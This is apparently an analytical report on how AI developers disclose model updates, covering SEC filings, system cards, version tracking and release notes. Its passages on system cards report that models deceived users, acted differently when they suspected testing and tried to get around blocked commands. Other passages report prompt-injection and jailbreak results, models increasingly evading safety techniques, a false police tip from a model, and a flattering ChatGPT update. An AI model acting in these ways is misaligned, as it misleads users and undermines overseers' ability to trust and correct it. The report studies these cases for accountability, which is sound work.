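Abraham and Bucknall themselves raise a different objection to the capability and drift triggers. If developers know which prompts the tests contain, they can keep the answers to those prompts stable while the model's behaviour changes on other prompts. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Even without cheating, engineers who rerun the tests before each release and fix whatever crosses the limit would gradually produce a model that is unusually stable on the tests.

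Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders a set that developers never see, but they acknowledge that neither would eliminate the problem. Rotation also makes it harder to compare results over time, because a lower score could come from a harder test. Testers would need to run the old and new versions of the model on the same fresh questions, which is possible only while the old version remains available.

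The component trigger is much harder to game this way because it depends on whether the company changed something, not on a score. But while outsiders can rerun a benchmark, they usually can't see whether a company has replaced a safety filter, so the log's completeness would depend on the company. Using both kinds of trigger makes sense because if outside tests detect a shift in a week with no log entry, a regulator knows to ask the company what changed that week.

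### Rules, enforcement and effects

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways disclosure rules fail. The paper is about training data, but its distinctions apply equally well to model updates.

The required document may not serve the rule's purpose. The EU wants training summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but an author would need to search the training data to find out whether a developer used her book, and the Act doesn't let her do that. Similarly, providers must keep their documentation "up-to-date", which produces an accurate description of the current model. Someone investigating a change also needs the earlier description, which Article 53 doesn't require providers to publish.

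Second, a well-designed rule may go unenforced. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while California's separate law on training data sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. But large fines don't make false summaries easier to detect. Outsiders with access only to the finished model can't verify most general statements about its training data, so the AI Office would have to inspect the data or rely on complaints.

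Third, companies may comply without any benefit to the public. Customers can't use a disclosure to choose a better model if all the leading developers train on much the same data. Companies may also respond in ways legislators didn't intend. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame on labels, they listed it on more products, because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A rule that punished AI developers only for missing log entries could have a similar result, with important changes hidden among hundreds of trivial ones. Standard categories and a short statement of the expected effect on users would make such a log easier to search. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format, and expect journalists, academics and nonprofits to do most of the reading.

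## Securities filings by AI companies

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish information about its finances and risks. When Anthropic prepared to go public in 2026, it disclosed more about its spending on computing than California's or the EU's AI law requires developers to make public. But these filings are written for investors, so they cover a model's behaviour mainly where it could affect revenue or lead to a lawsuit.

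### What companies file, and what counts as material

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1, describing its business, finances and risks. Once the shares trade, the company files annual reports (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). It also files a current report (Form 8-K) after certain major events, usually within four business days. The SEC publishes all of these in EDGAR, a free online database.

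A company must always file a current report for some events, such as a bankruptcy, but for others it must file one only if it judges them to be material. As the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) explains, US courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that might not happen, they weigh its probability against its size.

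Under this test, companies are more likely to disclose financial and legal risks than changes in a model's behaviour. Suppose an update makes Claude worse at translating Portuguese, and customers cancel $20 million of business in a quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the cancellations would be about 0.1% of that. A 2% chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit is an expected loss of $200 million. The lawsuit is more likely to appear in a filing, even if the model hasn't changed.

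The same change also becomes less material to investors as a company grows, even though more people would notice the bad translations. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the $20 million would have been about 1.4% of it.

In the opinion piece *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That is a fair description of the gap, but it is more a flaw in the law than in Anthropic's filing.

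### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that a company must publish every nonpublic draft at least 15 days before its road show, when it presents to large investors. Researchers can therefore compare what a company first planned to tell investors with what it eventually told them.

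Filings can show how the prices of new models affect revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic considered price cuts that came with new model versions together with contractual discounts, and put their combined effect on revenue at about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This disclosure confirms that new versions came with lower prices, but it doesn't separate the effect of the price cuts from that of the discounts or show whether the new versions gave better answers.

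Anthropic's statements about how its models might change are more general. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a flaw in current models could carry over into later versions of Claude and be hard to detect. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company added that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques.

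Quarterly results are a poor guide to service quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a drop in the quality of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, lasted until 20 April, yet Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026. Growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, but revenue alone can't show why. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames unpopular versions of Claude Opus, strong competition and data-retention issues with the Fable model, which Anthropic discusses in the filing. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

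Anthropic's status page is far more precise about faults. Its entry *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) names the model and four affected products, and records that the company released a fix at 10:40 UTC on 27 November, six minutes after it reported finding the cause. But the entry doesn't give the cause, and it concerns errors on requests to the model rather than a decline in the quality of its answers.

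ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The admission doesn't identify a safeguard, a model or a date. ABC News gives the example of a July 2026 case in which Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. That case gives researchers a date and place to start from, which the general admission does not.

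The figures on computing are the most exact. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion, more than a quarter of its operating expenses, on computing under short-term commitments. It told investors that this short-term computing costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The spending is not evidence that Anthropic cut what it spends on each answer. High computing costs give a company a reason to do so, for example by making the model reason less, but buying extra capacity is also a way to avoid such cuts.

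A researcher studying AI behaviour would want snapshot identifiers, test results from before and after each change, and a log of changes to system prompts and safety filters. The warnings that Nolan, ABC News and Carpenter quote contain none of these, and the SEC's forms have no item for them.

### What changed in a week

Anthropic amended its registration statement on 2 November, a week after publishing it. Rijo compared the two versions:

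| | 26 October | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter results | Not included | Revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million |
| Total purchase commitments and leases | Left blank | About $895.4 billion |
| Commitment to Google's cloud | $114.5 billion | About $121.3 billion |
| AI speeding up Anthropic's own research | No warning that a safety threshold was near | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

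The last row concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models. In October, it had already warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.

The new sentence is useful because it is dated and is about models that Anthropic has not yet released, a subject on which developers' reports under SB 53 are confidential. It is still weak evidence that anything changed within a week. Anthropic may have made new measurements, or its lawyers may have decided that investors should hear about estimates it already had. Because the sentence is about the pace of research, it is not evidence that the Claude on sale in November behaved differently from the one on sale in October.

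Anthropic's filing left out third-quarter results, which Mowshowitz attributed to timing. The quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too little time for the company to prepare full accounts to the required standard. He rejected claims that Anthropic was deliberately hiding the results, though the suspicion was understandable because the company had gone from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss. He expected the figures in the next amendment, and they appeared there five days after he wrote.

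By 17 November, Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). EDGAR keeps the earlier versions online, so anyone can compare the wording long after the offering.

### Why risk warnings are weak evidence of a change

Most of what Anthropic told investors about Claude's behaviour is in the risk factors, the part of a filing that lists what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

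Companies have a strong incentive to write long lists of risks. If something goes wrong and investors sue, a company is better off having warned them, and adding a warning has almost no downside. A new paragraph may therefore reflect a lawsuit against a competitor or advice from a law firm, even if no product has changed.

The usual wording is also conditional. "Our models may produce harmful output" is true both before and after a bad update, so the company can leave the sentence unchanged. Statements that something has already happened are better evidence. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over warnings that presented the misuse of user data as only a possibility when it had already happened. Companies therefore have good reason to write "have been and may in the future again be", as Anthropic did. That phrase shows that someone has got around Anthropic's safeguards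 at least once, which readers would already expect of a chatbot.

Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI in their annual reports rose from 55 for 2019 to 444 for 2024. The average number of AI terms per report rose from about one to 19, and most of the discussion moved from the business description to the risk factors. This is decent evidence that companies came to see AI as a possible source of loss. But the analysis counted a single mention of a term such as "machine learning" as disclosure, so a company could be among the 444 without deploying or changing any AI system.

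The length of a filing doesn't show how frank a company is either. Mills calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who read the filing as closely as he reads system cards, thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both can be right, because a company can be unusually open by Wall Street's standards and still sound calmer than many people who work on AI safety.

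### Current reports

Current reports ought to be more useful for tracking changes, since a specific event prompts each one. The Social Science Research Council collected AI-related current reports filed between 1 November 2022 and 18 September 2025. After removing duplicates, it had 7,856 reports from 1,741 companies, which it sorted by the numbered form item that each company had filed under.

The analysis found that the disclosures were almost exclusively about commercial matters. Companies used Item 1.01 for important agreements, such as model licences or computing contracts, and Item 2.02 for financial results. They mostly disclosed the effects of AI under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all for other events. Safety and guardrails "rarely feature", but the analysis doesn't count the reports that mention them.

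The Council had not yet fully analyzed the text of the reports, and an item number shows only the category a company chose. A report on a faulty model and a report on a new AI product could both fall under Item 8.01. The finding about safety is plausible, given what the form asks for, but it is provisional until someone reads or searches the reports.

The Council also notes that large technology companies filed few of these reports: 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta, 11 from Nvidia, 10 from Microsoft and nine from Google's parent, Alphabet. Together that is about 0.7% of the total, mostly because so many small companies mention AI. Each of the five still filed at least twice the average of 4.5 for all 1,741 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in those years, so the main developers of chatbots were largely outside the filing system.

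The Council proposes a separate item for AI incidents, modelled on the one the SEC created for cyberattacks in 2023. A company would have to report a failure or change that had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or results. The Council says a change to a model should not by itself require a report. It also suggests that companies review internally whether to file after weakening a guardrail, moving a core feature to another company's model, or seeing a sharp rise in harmful output. Those reviews would cover much of what researchers care about, but the public would see only the cases the company judged material.

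### Legal liability and checks against other claims

A registration statement has one advantage over a changelog because investors who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas SB 53 has a good-faith exception.

A company can be liable for a statement in a filing that no regulator has verified, however. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries a notice that the SEC has not judged the filing's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC publishes no equivalent of the FDA's decision on Fibresolve. Bloomberg Government counts 23 AI-related cases that the SEC has brought in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all small. Private lawsuits are a more likely check. The Council reports 7 class actions by investors over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the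 first part of 2025. Even these lawsuits cover only statements that matter to investors, so a wrong description of how often Claude refuses medical questions might carry no penalty.

Outsiders can check some statements against other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus records a deal to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The larger deals with Google and Amazon are harder to trace because those suppliers include them in broader disclosures without giving separate figures.

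Researchers can also compare what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. For example, if Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its safety research, but described that research in a system card as mostly human work, the two statements would be hard to reconcile. The comparison would not show which statement was wrong, but journalists, regulators and shareholders could ask the company to explain a specific discrepancy.

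## System cards: can a published evaluation be matched to the model in use?

System cards give test results for a named model, often beside those of the model it replaces, and the developer's account of its risks and safeguards. Filings for investors leave out much of this information. System cards are the best public evidence of how one model differs from the next, but they are much weaker evidence about the model a customer is using today, because developers seldom identify the exact version they tested and none gives outsiders a way to confirm it.

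### What a card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is more than 300 pages long. Over a third of it covers alignment, including tests of whether the model deceives users, takes reckless actions or behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Other chapters cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the model's apparent welfare and its general abilities. Strictly, the older term "model card" means a report on the model alone, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice model cards and system cards both mix information about the model with information about the software around it.

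The surrounding software matters a good deal for Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, plus classifiers that detect requests on subjects such as hacking and biology. The main API blocks these requests by default. In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers them instead, and the user sees a notice. That model was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was released. When Anthropic releases a newer Opus, answers to these requests can change even though Fable 5 has not.

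The card also reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt it uses on its website. That prompt doesn't apply to the API, so a company that builds a counselling app on the model can't rely on this fix.

Cards reveal much less about why a model changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to attacks, but it describes the training data in a single sentence about "diverse datasets", which is even vaguer than the description for GPT-5.

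### Useful and misleading comparisons

The Astra card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an AI agent. Gray Swan, an outside company, tried the same 1,810 attacks on both models. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Because both models were tested with the same attacks and number of attempts, the gap is good evidence that Astra behaves differently. It is weaker evidence that the model itself improved, because OpenAI describes the tested version as "safeguards-enabled", and the safeguards may account for some of the gain.

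OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. It kept each conversation the same up to the last turn, had both Sol and Astra write that turn, and used a monitoring model to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which complicates the comparison. The gap in serious cases remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks, but this removes only the suspicions that a model wrote down. In a later run on 50,319 tasks, Sol's rate of serious flags was 0.131%, compared with 0.135% in the first run, so the measure seems fairly stable.

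The main text of the same card reports that Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs, while an appendix that OpenAI added on 22 September reports 7.3%. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean Sol had become worse, because OpenAI had updated the test in between. The model may also have changed, since the card warns that results for older models may come from later versions of those models. Separating these explanations would require running both versions of the test on one snapshot of Sol.

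Even an unchanged test can exaggerate an improvement. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) about high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% of requests and Astra 97.3%. But OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, and warns that low scores for those models are to be expected. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 3 of every 100 attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new one about 97%. Related models tend to share weaknesses, so the real effect would be smaller, and Astra also did better on other tests. Still, the size of the gap is very weak evidence of how much safer Astra is.

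Test settings can also differ within a single card. In August 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a card for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. This is welcome, since developers usually write cards only for launches. According to the card, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but a customer who uses the highest setting can't look up how safe the model is at that setting.

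Comparing cards from different developers is harder still. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that companies may report the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, which makes it hard to write software that tracks changes.

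### The GPT-5 card and the versions customers could use

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system of several models. A router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. The card pairs each model with a predecessor, so readers can see what OpenAI believed it had improved. For example, on a test of flattery where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052.

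The card identifies the GPT-4o in that test only as the "most recent" one. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for excessive flattery, so the choice of version could affect the result considerably.

The labels for the new models are no more exact. Programmers could request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that connects this or any other snapshot to the models OpenAI evaluated. The snapshot's date is the day OpenAI published the card, so the snapshot was probably gpt-5-thinking or something very close to it. But OpenAI must have run its tests before that day, and may have run some on earlier versions.

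The system card doesn't name the snapshot that OpenAI tested, and this matters most when an outsider gets a different result. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time. Suppose a researcher repeats the test on the dated snapshot and gets 97%. The snapshot may not be the model that OpenAI tested, the filters around it may have changed, or the researcher may have graded more strictly. If the card had named the snapshot, she could at least rule out the first explanation.

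People who used ChatGPT had the further problem of the router. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models, so the mix of models could change from week to week. On the same jailbreak test, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. If the router sends a share *p* of such prompts to gpt-5-thinking, the overall rate is:

unsafe answers = *p* × 0.5% + (1 − *p*) × 6.6%

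The rate is 5.4% when *p* is 20% and 2.9% when *p* is 60%. These shares are invented, but they show that the rate could nearly halve or double without a change to either model's weights. Both figures in the card would still be correct, but neither would be the rate that users experienced.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

GPT-5 is typical in this respect. For their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about the disclosure practices of nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked four more questions about seven hosting companies. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and used the Internet Archive to recover older pages.

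The average developer scored 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the highest total, 23, and Meta the lowest, 8. The individual answers are more revealing:

| What the developer provides | How many do |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety figures, such as refusal rates | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that fixes the version | 5 of 9 |
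| A central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

Most of these companies test their models and publish figures, but they leave out the information that would connect those figures to the service.

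Anthropic's published evaluations can be partly matched to the models in use. The Claude Opus 4.7 card states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the company gives customers a fixed identifier for it. However, some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Similarly, the Fable 5 card includes some biological and chemical tests of an earlier version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare them directly. Reporting results from the most dangerous version is a cautious way to judge risk, but it is less useful for learning how the released model behaves.

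Even with a named snapshot, a customer has no independent proof that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match those in the evaluation. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider's own software writes it.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so small differences in the totals mean little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one, and any developer could refute a zero by pointing to a single page.

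Full verification is a very demanding standard, and a developer caught lying about its model names would face serious consequences. Most of the confusion over GPT-5 can be explained without fraud, and OpenAI could remove much of it by printing the snapshot's name beside each result. Verification would matter more if a developer had a reason to mislead, for example if it had quietly moved to a cheaper version.

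A tester who noted the date can use DeepSeek's changelog to find out which version "deepseek-chat" referred to on that day, but Abraham and Bucknall found no safety figures from DeepSeek to match to any version.

Chinese developers have rarely published safety results that can be matched to a specific model. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It matched a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 apparently had some disclosure, but no result that could be matched to a particular model. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also includes models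 from when system cards were rare everywhere, so it probably understates how much the companies disclose now.

Published evaluations are also harder to match to models sold through hosting companies, because a developer's system card doesn't necessarily describe the hosting company's service. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to GPT-5 by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

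### Identifying a model by its contents

One of the hosts, Replicate, partly solves this problem by identifying each version with a content hash, a short code computed from the files themselves. Changing a single bit of the files changes the code, and it is practically impossible to find different files with the same code. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so a tester can note the hash and request the same version months later.

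A developer could use hashes to link a card to a service:

1. Before testing, it computes a hash of the weights and another of the system prompt and filters.
2. It prints both hashes in the system card.
3. Its API returns the current hashes with every answer.

If the filter's hash changed in March and the hash of the weights did not, customers would know which part changed and when. A hash doesn't reveal the contents of a large file, so the developer would not have to disclose its weights or filters.

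This would make a false statement easier to define, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer to return the right hash. They can check an open model by downloading the weights and computing the hash themselves, but for a closed model they would need an auditor who can inspect the company's servers. Even when the hash matches, answers can differ because of the load on the server. Replicate's system is good evidence that developers could identify versions precisely, but it doesn't prove that verifying a closed model would be easy.

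Hashes also don't show how important a change is. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new hash for the GPT-5 system card's web page in early September 2026, but a comparison of the text showed that OpenAI had only updated some references and links.

### Late and missing cards

A company that publishes no system card for a model may be deliberately withholding test results. The known cases also have more ordinary explanations.

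Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a short card in April. The public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did not reduce the need for information. Still, a delay of a few weeks looks more like haste than an attempt to hide results.

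OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same spring and did not plan a card for it. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Outsiders can check whether OpenAI applies this rule consistently, but it is a poor rule for anyone tracking changes, because a model can be less capable than the best one on sale and still behave very differently from the one it replaces. OpenAI's cards have since covered more releases. In September 2026 it added an appendix to the Astra card for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another for "dots", a new kind of agent that runs on Astra.

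Elon Musk's xAI has the least consistent record. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It did publish a card for Grok 4.1, which Abraham and Bucknall note also corrected an error in the company's earlier reporting. In July 2026, the merged company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. Forkast, the trade site that carried Park's article, reported that the card was still missing at the next Grok release. Inexperience is not a good explanation, since the company had already written a card for Grok 4.1. But the missing card doesn't establish that bad test results were the reason, or that the company breached California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report but lets the developer choose its form.

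A card can also be published on time and still lack something the company promised. OpenAI published the Astra card at launch on 3 September 2026. Eleven days later, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, the watchdog that had objected to GPT-5.3-Codex. The group alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, and had not done so. The card contains many tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. As in the earlier dispute, the wording of OpenAI's commitment determines whether these tests count as the promised assessment.

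One way to test whether a company holds back system cards for strategic reasons would be to check whether its late cards contain worse results than its on-time ones. There are too few late cards for that comparison, and cards that were never published have no results to include. No internal messages about these cases are public either.

### Cards that change after publication

Some developers revise their cards and list the revisions at the front. The most consequential example is in the Fable 5 card. A reader copied a passage from the original version into Hacker News' *System Card* thread on Anthropic's new models. The passage described a safeguard that limited Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced language models, and said it "will not be visible to the user". A user who received a weak answer would not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited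 its effectiveness.

Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that an Opus model answers such requests, as with hacking and biology, and revised the card to match. The original plan was unusual because the company intended to hide the intervention from the people it affected, yet announced this in a public document. The card's date matters because the revision reflects a real change in the product. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on 10 June was using a system that the current card does not fully describe.

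Most revisions are corrections, and a reader could easily mistake some of them for changes in the model. On 25 June Anthropic changed the summary's rating of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low" because the summary had disagreed with the detailed chapter, not because the model had become safer. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a "1M token limit" in one test became "an unlimited token budget", which matters to anyone who tries to repeat the test.

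Other corrections affect how much a score is worth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the only material from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, in the model's training data was the public training set. The training data also included the public test set. The reported scores may well be valid, since they came from a separate set that Anthropic had not trained on, but the model was trained on more of the test's material than the card first disclosed.

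Developers can also mix up their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview initially attributed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic removed the quotation the next day.

Publishing these lists of revisions is more honest than editing the cards without comment, even though it makes a company look less consistent. But the lists are sometimes too brief to be useful. OpenAI disclosed on 22 September that it had corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after finding a misconfiguration. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so only people who saved the earlier card can tell how large the error was.

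### Whether disclosure is getting worse

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated the openness of 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

Part of that fall, like Sol's rise from 5% to 7.3%, happened because the test changed. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. It also covered a different group of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored just 14. Six companies did not prepare their own reports, so the researchers had to look for the information and may have missed some.

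Comparing the same companies in both years removes one of these problems. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators could easily account for the smallest declines, but are unlikely to explain all of Mistral's or Meta's. The clearest evidence, which doesn't depend on scores, is that AI21 disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

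A company's rating also depends heavily on what the researchers count. OpenAI has the highest total on the Silent Updates Scorecard, but in the 2025 Index it came second to last among the six companies that all three editions had covered. xAI tied for last place in the Index with a score of 14, but in the same month Mamirov and colleagues rated it among the best, at about 80%. Their system gives 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the Index also covers data, computing and use in detail. A high score on any of these scales therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader can trace a model from one version to the next.

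The Index does show that low scores are not inevitable, since IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy, so a company with a popular chatbot may not face the same incentives.

### Contracts that restrict outside testing

If developers don't verify their own claims, outsiders can test the models, but the contract may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Although Cohere ranks near the top of their Scorecard, its terms explicitly prohibit use of the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, one of the hosts, also forbids benchmarking.

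The case against the other five developers is less direct. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid customers to use their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that a company could interpret this ban broadly enough to cover benchmarking. They cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which press reports linked partly to benchmarking. This is weak evidence of a threat to independent researchers, because OpenAI is a direct competitor and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

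The clauses may still discourage people. A university laboratory that studies Claude may also train its own models, and its lawyers can't be sure that Anthropic would regard the two activities as separate. Losing an account would especially damage a study of updates, because a tester who misses a month can't go back and collect the old version's answers.

Developers have real reasons for the restrictions. A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, which takes thousands of systematic requests that can look much like a benchmark run. Testers who search for jailbreaks can also look like attackers.

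Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for academic research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall intend the safe harbor to accompany their proposed rules on which updates developers must disclose. Comparable protections already exist in copyright law and for whistleblowers.

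If testers had to give notice in advance, a developer could treat their accounts differently from everyone else's, so notice after the test would be safer. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude companies that sell monitoring services, and perhaps businesses that test a model before relying on it, although both have good reasons to look for unannounced updates. It might be better to bar testers only from using the answers to train a competing model, since that is the harm the developers' clauses are mainly meant to prevent.

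## ChatGPT and Grok in 2025: changes that release notes described poorly or not at all

A release note may be the only public record of a chatbot update too small to get a system card. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and described it in the release note as an improvement. In September, the company began sending some messages to a different model without publishing a release note. Elon Musk's xAI blamed three scandals that year on changes to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. It started publishing those instructions after the second scandal.

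### The GPT-4o update, day by day

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The dates of the changes below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Entry in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began rolling out the update | None |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout | "Improvements to GPT-4o" |
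| Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt late at night to reduce the flattery | None |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours | None |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback | The update is withdrawn because of "overly agreeable responses" |

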